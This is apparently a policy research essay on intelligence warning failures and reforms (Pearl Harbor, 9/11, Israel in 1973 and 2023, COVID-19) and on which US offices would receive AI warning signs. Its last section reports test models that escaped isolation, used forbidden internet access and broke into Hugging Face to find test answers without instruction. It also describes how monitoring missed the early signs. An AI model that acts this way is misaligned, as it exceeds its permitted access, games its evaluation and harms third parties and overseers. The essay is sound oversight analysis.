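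*U.S. Intelligence Organization and Policy* (2008), a review of Posner's books in the *Alberta Law Review*, describes his argument for having several agencies look at the same material. Posner compared an intelligence chief to a central economic planner. The economist Friedrich Hayek had argued that planners fail because the knowledge they need exists only in pieces, held by people who often contradict one another. Posner thought intelligence was similar. He saw having several agencies as a safeguard because they would develop different sources and interpretations, whereas a single organisation would tend to settle on one view.

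He also explained why dissent inside one organisation is rare. An analyst who is wrong along with colleagues shares the blame with them, but one who dissents and is wrong takes all of it. Even a dissenter who is right about the danger may get a date wrong and lose credibility.

Posner's argument applies better to judging intelligence than to pooling it. According to the review, he believed that agencies had already corrected most of the defects in information-sharing before 9/11. The CIA cables about Mihdhar and Hazmi are strong evidence against this, and sharing the two men's names would not have required anyone to master all of the government's intelligence.

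Separate agencies do not always offer different views, as their joint estimate on China in November 1950 showed. Keeping agencies apart allows them to disagree, but they may still reason in the same way.

A more general difficulty, according to the *Alberta Law Review* article, is that intelligence has nothing like a price system. A trader who knows something others don't can profit without persuading them, but an analyst with a correct minority view achieves nothing until an official reads it and acts. Several agencies therefore need a coordinator who makes them confront one another's interpretations and brings the result to someone who can decide. The article would give this job to a facilitator rather than the "quarterback" the 9/11 Commission wanted. But a facilitator who can only arrange meetings may leave a disagreement unresolved, so someone also needs a duty to respond to it.

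In 2006, in remarks excerpted in OODA Loop's *Via AEI*, Posner guessed that the reorganisation would "amount to rather little". He compared its supporters to a baseball commissioner who, scandalised that the best hitters fail 70% of the time, reorganises the leagues to fix it. The National Interest's *Unintelligent Design* was harsher, calling the DNI's job "a lemon" that appealed to people because it was a visible change they could put their hopes in. The House Intelligence Committee's favourable verdict on NCTC in 2026 counts somewhat against this criticism.

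### Israel in 1973: one estimator

Israel was surprised by attacks in 1973 and 2023, and it changed how it assessed intelligence in the years between. Aman, the military intelligence service, had been the main assessor of strategic threats since the country's earliest days. Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, and Shin Bet, the domestic security service, mostly ran operations.

In 1963, a decade before the surprise attack that began the Yom Kippur War, the Yadin-Sherf commission warned Israel against relying on a single agency's assessments. Roll (2025), in *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?*, describes how the commission proposed a stronger research department in the Foreign Ministry as a counterweight to Aman, the military intelligence directorate, and an intelligence adviser for the prime minister. The government did not carry out most of these proposals.

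On Yom Kippur, 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. The official inquiry, the Agranat Commission (1974), blamed the surprise mainly on the head of Aman, Major-General Eliyahu Zeira, and his deputy for research. They had held to a theory, known as "the conception", that Egypt would not go to war until its air force could strike deep into Israel and paralyse the main airfields, and that Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt.

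Aman received many warnings in the days before the war, and the enemy forces along the front lines were larger than ever. Its analysts explained the Egyptian forces as part of an exercise and the Syrian ones as defensive. They were also less inclined to look further because of the theory. Zeira did not use the additional means of gathering information available to him, which the commission thought might have revealed something important.

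On Friday 5 October, Aman's confidence began to weaken, but its summary still put the probability of war at "low" and even "lower than low". At about 4:30 the next morning, Zeira reported that war would begin at six that evening. It began at about two in the afternoon, so Israel had less than ten hours after the warning to mobilise the reserves its defence depended on.

Aman had also promised the army that it would always give enough notice for an orderly mobilisation. The commission found no grounds for such an absolute promise. The army relied on the promise completely and had no detailed plan for the regular forces to hold both fronts alone after a surprise attack. This resembles Sagan's overcompensation, because trust in the warning system led planners to neglect the defences they would need if it failed.

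The Agranat Commission called Aman's research department "the only body in the country engaged in intelligence research". The department's estimate was the only one that reached the Chief of Staff, the defence minister, the prime minister and the cabinet. According to Roll, Zvi Zamir, the head of Mossad, dissented and correctly warned the government about Egyptian and Syrian intentions, but the government did not heed him.

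Bar (2025), a former senior Israeli intelligence officer, writes in *Intelligence and the “Unknown Unknown”* that the Americans accepted Israel's view that the movements were an exercise and passed it back to Israel, reinforcing Israel's belief in it. He describes this as a closed cycle of mutual affirmation. On this account, the American assessment was not an independent second opinion, because both services were relying on Israel's judgement.

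Aman came close to meeting the five-part test of a responsible office. It received the warning reports, had a clear duty to judge them, could order more collection and reported to the country's leaders. Its chief, Zeira, was also held accountable for the failure when the commission recommended removing him, his deputy and the Chief of Staff. Having one estimator made it easy to say who was at fault, and it also protected ministers, because the commission held that the defence minister was not obliged to go beyond his military advisers' recommendations.

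Earlier mobilisation could have helped, as could a second estimator. The commission thought that the Chief of Staff should have recommended a partial mobilisation at the start of that week, on the evidence he already had, and an extensive one by Friday morning, even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear.

### Israel in 2023: several agencies and one assumption

The Agranat Commission wanted what Roll calls "analytic pluralism". It made four main recommendations:

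- The prime minister should have an intelligence adviser from outside the military.
- The Foreign Ministry's research unit should grow stronger and take charge of political analysis.
- Aman should concentrate on military questions.
- Mossad should have its own analysis unit.

The Foreign Ministry set up a Research and Planning Department in response to the criticism, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*. The army also created a "devil's advocate" unit to argue against the prevailing view. Bar recalls that the agencies began competing to challenge one another's assumptions. Much of this competition may have been for politicians' attention, but he thinks it improved the analysis.

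In Roll's less cheerful account, most of the recommendations did not last. Zamir blamed Aman, which refused to give up its position, and the politics of 1974. Two powerful ministers, Shimon Peres and Yigal Alon, did not want Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin to gain so much authority over intelligence, and Rabin did not think the matter worth a quarrel. Later reviews returned to the same problem, and one in 2003–2004 proposed moving strategic and political intelligence to Mossad. Israel achieved partial pluralism over the decades, but Aman kept the leading role in assessing intelligence.

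On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Islamist movement that ruled the Gaza Strip, attacked Israel by surprise. Aman and Shin Bet shared responsibility for assessing Gaza, though not necessarily equally. Both believed that Hamas valued its rule over Gaza too much to risk a war, and that fear of Israeli retaliation would deter it. Roll traces this belief to a considerable extent to Israel's political leaders, who had built their Palestinian strategy on it. Plenty of evidence contradicted the belief, including some from the last hours before the attack.

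The belief also led Israel to give priority to Lebanon and Iran, and so to collect less of the evidence that could have corrected it. In May 2023 the intelligence officer of the army's southern command warned that Unit 8200, which does much of the army's intelligence collection, was directing too little effort at Gaza, but nobody closed the gap. Shin Bet later found in its own review that it had also collected too little intelligence there.

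Some people did dissent. A sergeant in Unit 8200, known as "V", wrote to senior intelligence officers in late September or early October that Hamas's plan was "no longer a plan only on paper". IDA, an American defence research institute, quotes the e-mail and a lieutenant colonel's response to the sergeant's warnings: "It sounds imaginary to me." The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel’s October 7 Intelligence Failures* concludes that, despite the devil's advocate unit, Israel had no effective institutional process for questioning assumptions.

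If a devil's advocate unit argues against the prevailing view every time, a minister learns nothing from the fact that it objects. Only the content of the objection can persuade, and a busy minister may not read it. An objection from an office that usually agrees is harder to ignore.

One reading of 2023 is that Israel never really tried redundancy, because Aman stayed dominant. Roll's history supports this reading for the country as a whole, but it is less convincing for Gaza, where a second agency had a real share of the work and made the same mistake. A third agency with the same assumption, the same limited intelligence collection and the same political leaders would probably not have changed the result. Roll points out that in 1973, when Israel had one official estimator, a senior figure had argued for a different view for months, but that there was no such figure in 2023.

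Pearl Harbor and 9/11 show that the number of agencies is a poor measure of redundancy. A better measure is how often the agencies reach different conclusions from the same evidence, and whether they can gather their own evidence. Two cases cannot show how often a second agency's estimate helps, especially since successful warnings attract less attention.

### Pool in one place, judge in several

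Pooling evidence benefits most from a single centre. In the earlier example of three agencies with one indicator each, allowing any one agency to issue a warning would not have helped, because none had enough evidence to justify one. Several assessors can catch one another's mistakes only if each can see most of the evidence.

It is better to have two or three offices judge the evidence than one. Each should write down its conclusion before it sees the others', because a negotiated text tends to hide disagreement, as the Watch Committee's did. The offices also need some sources of their own, because errors in a shared file can mislead all of them. They need separate superiors too, or an analyst who contradicts one office contradicts the person who controls promotions in all of them. The second office provides most of the gain. In the example with the 6% shared blind spot, the any-one rule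 reduces misses from 30% to about 12% with a second office and 7.6% with a third.

Delivering warnings is better left to one office, with a duty to report disagreements and no power to suppress them. If each judge has a separate route to the president, the president can simply listen to the most agreeable one. The government can also attach different responses to different levels of agreement. When one judge out of three sees a danger, officials could be obliged to take minor steps, such as collecting more intelligence or checking that forces are ready. They would take major steps only when two agree. If the judges' mistakes are independent and the rates used above hold, the government would respond in some way to 97.3% of real dangers and would take major steps by mistake in only 0.7% of quiet months. Using the means of collection that Zeira left unused in 1973 would have been a minor step.

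The same rule could not apply to every analyst. If 100 analysts each independently raised a false alarm in 5% of quiet months, more than 99% of quiet months would have at least one false alarm. Agencies therefore have to filter their analysts' warnings, and some will discard a correct one. However, an analyst whose superior rejects a warning could have the right to take it to a second office. That right would have helped Sergeant V only if the second office doubted that Hamas was deterred, and Israel does not seem to have had such an office in 2023.

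## Why reforms tend to prepare for the previous failure

Reforms usually fit the last disaster better than the next one, because reformers know the last one in detail and can only guess at what comes next. After 1973, Israel tried to ensure that a single agency's theory would be challenged, but in 2023 two agencies shared a mistaken theory about a different enemy. The United States designed its 2004 reforms around terrorists from abroad, and five years later an American officer attacked an American base.

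### From a disaster to a narrow mandate

The process has five steps:

1. A disaster opens a short period in which large changes are politically possible.
2. An inquiry asks what would have stopped that disaster.
3. Legislators write the answer into an office's mandate.
4. Staff and budgets follow the mandate.
5. Public interest fades, often before anyone has widened the mandate or finished the reform.

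Reforms begin to narrow when an inquiry sets out to explain a particular failure. People investigating 9/11 were bound to look for suspects left off watchlists and cables that agencies hadn't shared. They had much less reason to ask whether the same agencies would notice a foreign spy or an epidemic. Once a law names one danger, an official who spends money on another may seem to be neglecting the job.

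In *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied how earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents change policy. He calls them "focusing events", sudden calamities that make citizens and policymakers pay more attention to a problem and often press for solutions. Many disasters have little effect on policy. In lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, he says Hurricane Andrew, which struck Florida in 1992, was the only hurricane he knew of that had influenced state policy as much as the Northridge earthquake and the other disasters he showed.

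Birkland's *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* (2009) argues that authorities often produce "lessons learned" documents to prove that they have done something, without addressing the real causes. That description is too harsh for the Pearl Harbor and 9/11 inquiries, which traced particular messages from desk to desk. But even an accurate account of one failure can lead to a remedy that is too narrow.

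American emergency management after 2001 went through all five steps. Birkland points out in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* that the emergency response in New York and at the Pentagon had been reasonably well organised, given the scale of the attacks. The response gave little reason to rebuild the system, but Congress moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) into a new Department of Homeland Security and took away its work on preparing for disasters. Local authorities received money for equipment to deal with chemical, biological and nuclear terrorism. Planning had previously followed an "all-hazards" approach, which uses the same basic arrangements for a flood, an accident or a bomb, but federal planners now worked mainly from terrorist scenarios.

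In August 2005 Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, and the federal response was slow and confused. Birkland considers this a predictable result of the new priorities. He qualifies this by noting that FEMA had begun to decline before September 2001, that city officials failed to carry out their own plan, and that the storm might have overwhelmed even a better agency. In 2006 Congress gave FEMA back its preparedness work. Just over three years after the storm, Birkland judged that the opportunity for major change had passed, with the economy in crisis and wars continuing in Iraq and Afghanistan.

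### Counterterrorism and counterintelligence

The 9/11 Commission proposed the National Counterterrorism Center to unify intelligence and planning "against Islamist terrorists across the foreign-domestic divide". Congress broadened the center's subject to all terrorism except purely domestic cases. In its 2026 review, the House Intelligence Committee found that many of the reforms were designed to detect foreign contacts, travel and communications, and so are poorly suited to homegrown attackers. Preventing homegrown attacks depends more on local police and on people who know the attackers.

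The House Intelligence Committee's broader criticism, made when it announced the review, was that the country had had "an understandable myopia on counterterrorism" for nearly 20 years. It said the lessons of counterterrorism had not carried over to other fields such as counterintelligence, the work of finding and stopping foreign spies. No intelligence agency has to share counterintelligence information with the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, although that center, like NCTC, is part of ODNI.

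According to the committee, counterintelligence still rewards investigations, indictments and prosecutions more than disrupting operations before they do harm, much as the FBI's counterterrorism work did before 2001. The committee called the current situation "eerily similar" to counterterrorism before 9/11. It wants ODNI to consider requiring every agency to share counterintelligence information with the center.

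The focus on terrorism explains only part of this neglect. By the committee's account, attention and money for counterintelligence had already fallen when the Cold War ended. The committee also cites two Chinese hacking groups, Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon, which penetrated American infrastructure and went undetected for years. Private companies own much of that infrastructure, so better sharing among intelligence agencies might not have exposed the groups. The missing duty to share is clearer evidence that the reform was narrow, because Congress had already written such a duty for terrorism and could have copied it.

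The 2001 attacks also influenced the committee's own advice. The committee asks the intelligence agencies to address "black swan" risks from AI, meaning rare and unexpected disasters, but it sees those risks "most prominently in the terrorism space". Its main example is a model that helps terrorists build a biological weapon. The danger is real, but it is a new version of one the 9/11 Commission emphasised.

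### The biosecurity center

The 9/11 Commission also recommended a center for intelligence on the spread of weapons of mass destruction, partly because al-Qaeda had tried to acquire them. Congress provided for it in the 2004 Act as the National Counterproliferation Center. The center gained responsibility for disease only in March 2022, two years into the COVID-19 pandemic. That month Congress renamed it the National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center and told it to lead the intelligence agencies' work on foreign biological threats, including diseases that could cause a pandemic.

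That arrangement lasted less than three and a half years, until ODNI moved the center's main functions into other offices as part of its August 2025 cuts. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* estimated that this would save about $29 million a year, roughly 4% of the savings expected from the whole reorganisation. It justified the move by saying that the National Intelligence Council already monitored the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and that "taking action to address global health issues" was well outside ODNI's core mission.

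Neither reason settles who should watch for a natural outbreak. The Council's work on weapons may not cover one, and warning of a disease is different from acting on global health. The committee acknowledged that ODNI had judged the center redundant, but said the pandemic had shown that the agencies must be able to collect and analyse intelligence on biological threats.

Congress then made the change permanent. A law of 18 December 2025 required the DNI to close the center and abolish its director's post within 180 days, according to Counsel Stack's *National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center*, which reproduces the statute and its amendments. The duty to lead intelligence work on biological threats formally passed to the DNI, who has the whole Intelligence Community to manage, whereas the center's director had only weapons and disease to think about.

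ODNI may have been right that a separate center wasn't worth the money. But the danger of a pandemic had not obviously fallen since 2022, so fading interest and the wish to shrink ODNI explain the change better than any new evidence about disease.

### The health regulations after SARS

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), caused by a new coronavirus, spread to 29 countries and territories in 2003, infecting 8,096 people and killing 774. Governments had been negotiating revisions to the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on how countries and the World Health Organization (WHO) report and respond to outbreaks, for about a decade. SARS prompted them to finish quickly. They adopted the revised regulations in 2005, and the regulations took effect in 2007.

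COVID-19, which another coronavirus causes, tested them. The Independent Panel's *COVID-19* (2021), the main report of a group that reviewed the international response for the WHO, reconstructs how the alarm was raised:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 December 2019 | Health officials in Wuhan, China, send hospitals urgent notices about an unexplained pneumonia |
| 31 December | The WHO learns of the outbreak by three separate routes |
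| 5 January 2020 | The WHO alerts all governments |
| 20 January | Chinese experts confirm publicly that the disease spreads between people |
| 22–23 January | The WHO's emergency committee splits on whether to recommend its highest alarm |
| 30 January | The WHO declares an international emergency, its highest alarm, with 98 cases in 18 countries outside China |
| 11 March | The WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic, with 118,000 cases in 114 countries |

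The panel concluded that the alert system was too slow for a fast-moving respiratory disease, and PBS's *International panel calls for overhaul of pandemic preparedness efforts* quotes its finding that the system's bias was "towards inaction". The panel's co-chair, Helen Clark, had already compared it to "an analog system in a digital age", as quoted in UN News' *Independent panel finds critical early failings in COVID-19 response* (2021). Software that scans news reports had picked up the outbreak within a day, but the regulations required officials to verify information, protect confidentiality and meet set criteria before declaring an emergency. The panel thought that the outbreak had probably met those criteria by 22 January, and that the WHO could have told countries to assume the disease was spreading between people until evidence showed otherwise.

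It is less clear that the regulations were slow because governments had prepared for another SARS. People with SARS did not pass on the virus until several days after they fell ill, so screening and isolation could contain it, and waiting for confirmation did less harm than with a disease that spreads before symptoms appear. But the revised rules also listed smallpox, polio and new types of influenza as possible emergencies alongside SARS, and they covered any other event that met two of four general conditions, such as being unusual or likely to spread abroad. Governments also wanted to protect travel and trade from unnecessary restrictions, which may explain the cautious procedure better than SARS does.

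A faster alarm would have helped only if governments had acted on it. The panel judged that the declaration came about eight days late. Another 41 days passed before the WHO used the word "pandemic", and many governments did little until then. The panel called February 2020 "a lost month". If an outbreak doubles every five days, cases grow about threefold in eight days and nearly 300-fold in 41. Real outbreaks don't grow this steadily, but the example shows why the delay in acting probably mattered more than the delay in declaring an emergency.

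Between 2009 and the COVID-19 pandemic, at least 11 high-level panels and commissions wrote 16 reports on pandemic preparedness, and governments never carried out most of their recommendations. After Ebola struck west Africa in 2014, a United Nations panel asked for a high-level council of the General Assembly. A task force later proposed a temporary reporting mechanism instead, and in 2018 the WHO and the World Bank set up a board to monitor preparedness.

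Interest faded again after COVID-19. In May 2022 the panel said the world still had "the very same tools and the same system" as in December 2019, according to Cyprus Mail's *World in no better place to fight pandemics than before Covid* (2022). Clark later said leaders had "turned away from pandemic preparedness", as quoted in Health Policy Watch's *World is not ready for the next pandemic*. Governments still amended the regulations in 2024 to add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and adopted a separate pandemic agreement in 2025. The new level addresses a problem from early 2020, when many governments did not realise that the WHO had already declared its highest level of alarm.

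### When preparing for a repeat makes sense

Disasters do repeat. Al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen sent a bomber onto an American airliner eight years after 9/11, and the virus that caused COVID-19 is related to the one that caused SARS. Suppose one reform would prevent 60% of repeats of the last attack and no other attacks, while a general reform at the same cost would prevent 20% of attacks of every kind. The two would prevent the same number of attacks if a third of future attacks were repeats, and the narrow reform would be better if the share were higher. It would prevent 30% of all attacks if half were repeats, but only 12% if a fifth were.

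The reform itself can change that share. Terrorists adapt when one method becomes harder, and the committee describes al-Qaeda and Islamic State turning to regional branches and to followers who act alone. Hurricanes don't adapt to levees, so narrow preparation should stay useful for longer against natural hazards than against an intelligent opponent.

Hindsight also makes narrow reforms look worse than they are. If a reform prevents every repeat of the last disaster, all later disasters will be of other kinds, and critics will say that it prepared for the wrong thing. The committee's chairman, Rick Crawford, said in August 2026 that the post-9/11 reforms had largely succeeded in helping to prevent another attack on that scale. The committee acknowledged that other factors also contributed, but his point is a fair reply to anyone who judges the reforms only by what they missed.

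Some gains also carried over to other dangers. The committee found that intelligence sharing in general had "greatly improved" since 2001, partly because of better technology, although agencies have recently been publishing more reports that only their own leaders can see. After SARS, governments in the worst-affected parts of Asia set up clear chains of command and central health agencies, which they quickly adapted to COVID-19. Countries that had faced Ebola, a very different disease, used that experience to coordinate their response and recruit extra workers. The panel judged these national preparations much more favourably than the regulations, although both followed SARS. Officials in those countries had practised making decisions together and could use that practice against a disease with different symptoms.

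### Evidence that would distinguish the two

Scorecards are unlikely to show whether a reform is narrow or general. Several schemes rated countries' readiness for epidemics before COVID-19, but the Independent Panel found that none of the rankings predicted how well countries would do. The United States had the highest overall score on one of them. The panel recommended regular drills and wanted assessments to examine how a system works under real stress.

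Other evidence would be more useful:

| Evidence | What a narrow reform would produce | What a general reform would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises with familiar and unfamiliar dangers | Good results only on the familiar one | Similar results on both |
| Sharing of information on subjects the law does not name | Little change | Clear improvement |
| Staff and money after the original danger recedes | Cuts, or work that stays on the old subject | A move to new dangers |
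| Comparison with similar bodies that were not reformed | An advantage only when the last disaster repeats | An advantage in new kinds of crisis too |

By these standards, the 2004 reforms had mixed results. Information sharing improved in general, but the strongest duty to share applied only to terrorism. The biosecurity center did not last long enough to be judged on anything except its staffing and funding.

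The House committee has proposed another test of what agencies have learned, in which they study their correct judgements as well as their failures and ask how the same reports would have changed an assessment if they had been about a different country or scenario. Analysts who are alarmed by a set of reports about a terrorist group, but not by equivalent reports about a foreign spy or a laboratory, have probably learned to recognise only one kind of threat. Agencies could run this test every year without waiting for another disaster.

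## Who receives AI warning signs in the United States government

OpenAI is a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models. In July 2026, models it was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, and nobody had told them to attack anyone. The damage was limited, but OpenAI missed several early signs, and Hugging Face announced the attack before either company knew that OpenAI's models had carried it out.

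### How OpenAI learned that its models were responsible

OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test to measure everything the models could do. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's later technical report. "Agents" are models set up to carry out tasks on their own.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
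| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent exchanging messages with others, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, which responders trace to the cybersecurity test; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that someone has taken control of an internal system, and they shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
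| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

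OpenAI first suspected its own models nine days after the first break-in and more than three weeks after the June alert. Its monitoring tools had collected useful signs, but nobody considered them together. In early July, responders repaired the damaged system and reported the flaw to the company that made the software. The leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not realise that the agents were communicating with one another or understand why it mattered.

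OpenAI says that behaviour like this does not always fit the usual categories of safety and security incidents, so recognising it can take several specialist teams. The company is now defining which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who may halt a test. It accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. But the agents' task was to find ways into software, so hostile-looking activity was weaker evidence of trouble in this test than it would have been elsewhere in the company.

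By 16 July, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was. OpenAI knew its agents had misbehaved but had not yet learned that they had reached Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had left behind. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The companies made the connection within hours of comparing their evidence, but no outside office was responsible for making them compare it.

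### Who had to be told

Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Police and prosecutors mainly want to know who committed a crime and whether they meant to. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, and someone who helped write the company's technical review told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". These answers may settle who is to blame, but someone giving a warning would also need to ask what a more capable model might do in the same position.

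The federal government often learns of serious incidents only when a company chooses to disclose them, according to *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Some states have their own reporting laws. The commentary cites Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, who points out that companies feel more pressure to disclose incidents that harm outsiders. If OpenAI's agents had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, Hugging Face would have had no reason to raise the alarm. An OpenAI employee told Time that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company.

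### The June order and its focus on hacking

President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, about five weeks before the break-in. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a process for assessing powerful models. CISA helps protect civilian networks.

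The process has two parts. The agencies must develop classified tests of how good AI models are at cyber operations, and the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies must also design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is developing meets the threshold. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence.

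Even if this arrangement had been ready in July, it would have been a poor fit for OpenAI's research prototype. The government's 30 days come before a planned release, and OpenAI did not plan to release the prototype. The company could have volunteered it for assessment, since the order covers models under development, but the order did not require this. This matters because developers use their newest models internally before releasing them. As of early 2026, those models were about two months ahead of what the public could use, according to CNAS.

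The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies further possible gaps. Major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The order also provided no new money and left it unclear which organisations would do some of the technical work.

The order also directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, opened on 14 July, two days before Hugging Face announced the attack. It gathers reports of flaws from government and industry, ranks them and coordinates repairs, but it cannot order a company to fix anything. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), the administration had not said which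 agency would run it from day to day. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reported that experts thought the government had oversold it but expected it to help organisations decide which flaws to fix first.

A clearinghouse of this kind could have passed on information about the software flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited, but it was not set up to assess the more worrying fact that the agents had exploited them without being told to.

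### What CAISI and the Director of National Intelligence are supposed to do

The government's main source of technical expertise on advanced AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. When the department renamed the center in 2025, it asked CAISI to evaluate risks such as cyber attacks and biological weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems. Developers take part by agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI have made their models available for testing before release since 2024, and other leading developers have since joined, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank that supports keeping the tests voluntary.

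CAISI receives about $10 million a year from Congress, whereas Britain's AI Security Institute has about $88 million, by CNAS's figures. Executive Order 14409 does not mention CAISI by name. It gives the Commerce Secretary a consulting role through the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI. One reason to let the NSA lead on hacking is that it has secret knowledge of cyber operations that CAISI lacks. But this arrangement leaves CAISI, the office with the broadest technical knowledge of AI, without a leading role in the government's main process for examining new models.

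On 5 June, three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. Most of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is about getting AI into military and intelligence use quickly. It also makes three requests of the DNI that bear on warning:

- Give priority to collecting and analysing intelligence on foreign AI that threatens the United States.
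- Work with the military and the NSA to form partnerships with willing companies, which may include sharing threat intelligence and testing models together.
- Help write a risk strategy and testing methods for the AI that national security agencies use.

None of these clearly covers an American company losing control of its own model. The memorandum defines "AI incident response", but its published text assigns that work to no one. The definition covers AI systems that perform badly or lose data, but does not obviously cover one capable enough to break into another company. A classified annex, due within 90 days, may contain more detail.

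The memorandum directs the DNI to look abroad, as the intelligence agencies did in 2001, although several of the most capable models are in the United States. The division again has a good reason, since many Americans would not want intelligence agencies examining the private work of domestic companies. But if the DNI does not watch for danger in the United States, another office has to.

### What has changed since August

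The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework. It did not publish the document, the tests or the date when companies would start using it, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). In September, the administration reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for the records. But it later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A developer that knows the test questions can train a model to do well on them, which is a good reason to keep the tests secret. It is harder to see why the public cannot know which agency receives a warning and what it must do next.

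By September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* had linked to a report on a hacking incident disclosed by Anthropic and described the incident as the fourth of its kind. Someone needs to compare incidents at different companies, and the government soon created a body that might do so.

On 29 September, executives from major AI companies met Trump at the White House and signed a voluntary accord calling for stronger internal controls and reviews of models. Five days later, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred term for AI. Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026) lists the task force's leaders as Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's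 personnel office. They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the Force adopted its charter in mid-October. According to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the Force started a 120-day clock and told AI companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". If the clock started in mid-October, it will run out in mid-February 2027.

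The Force is the closest thing the United States has to an office responsible for AI warning. It has asked for the kind of information that nobody outside OpenAI had in June, and its leaders can go directly to the president. However, its job is much broader than warning, because Trump assigned it to coordinate the government's efforts and its dealings with companies and the public. Telling companies to report incidents also does not establish who must read the reports, compare them and decide whether they indicate a danger.

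Another difficulty is that CISA is absent from the project, although the June order had made it one of the three lead agencies (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). The Force also has to reconcile what Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, calls "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". Clayton must lead it while running ODNI with a much reduced staff. According to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, Clayton may also allow the companies to set up their own body for safety and security standards.

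### Four dangers and the five-part test

The table applies the test for a responsible office to four ways AI could cause a catastrophe. It is based on published documents, so the secret framework, the classified annex or the Force's later work may fill some of the gaps.

| What a responsible office needs | Cyberattack using an American model | Biological misuse of an American model | Loss of control inside a developer | A dangerous foreign model |
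|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to all relevant information | Partial: developers may share models before release | Partial: developers may let CAISI test models | Gap: depends on what companies report | Partial: agencies can collect intelligence, but may miss secret work |
| A duty to judge it | Partial: the NSA judges what models can do, not who will use them | Gap: outside the June order's process; CAISI tests by agreement | Gap: no office clearly has this duty | Yes: the DNI must prioritise analysis |
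| Power to ask for more | Gap: developers can decline | Gap: developers can decline | Gap: the Force has demanded reports, but its power to enforce this is unclear | Yes: the DNI can set priorities for collection |
| A route to a decision-maker | Yes: the NSA's director consults White House officials | Partial: CAISI is several levels below the president | Partial: the Force reports to the president | Yes: the DNI advises the president |
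| Answering for failure | Partial: the NSA's director decides, but under a secret framework | Gap: no single office to hold responsible | Gap: no single office to hold responsible | Partial: the DNI has the task, but the work is secret |

The government is best prepared to warn of a dangerous foreign model, because intelligence agencies already do similar work. It is least prepared to warn of a loss of control of AI inside an American company. This is partly because the June order concentrated on hacking. Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking had prompted the order.

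The Hugging Face break-in belongs in two columns of the table because it was a cyberattack that happened when a developer lost control of its models. The NSA's tests could show that a model is able to break into a company, but not necessarily whether it might do so without being asked. An office responsible only for cyber capabilities could do its job well and still miss that risk.

Recognizing a biological threat from AI can require intelligence as well as test results. Suppose CAISI finds that a new model gives useful advice on growing a dangerous virus, while an intelligence agency learns that a terrorist group is trying to hire a virologist. Each finding might be only mildly alarming alone. Together they would justify an urgent warning, but no published rule requires CAISI and the agency to send them to the same person or office for assessment.

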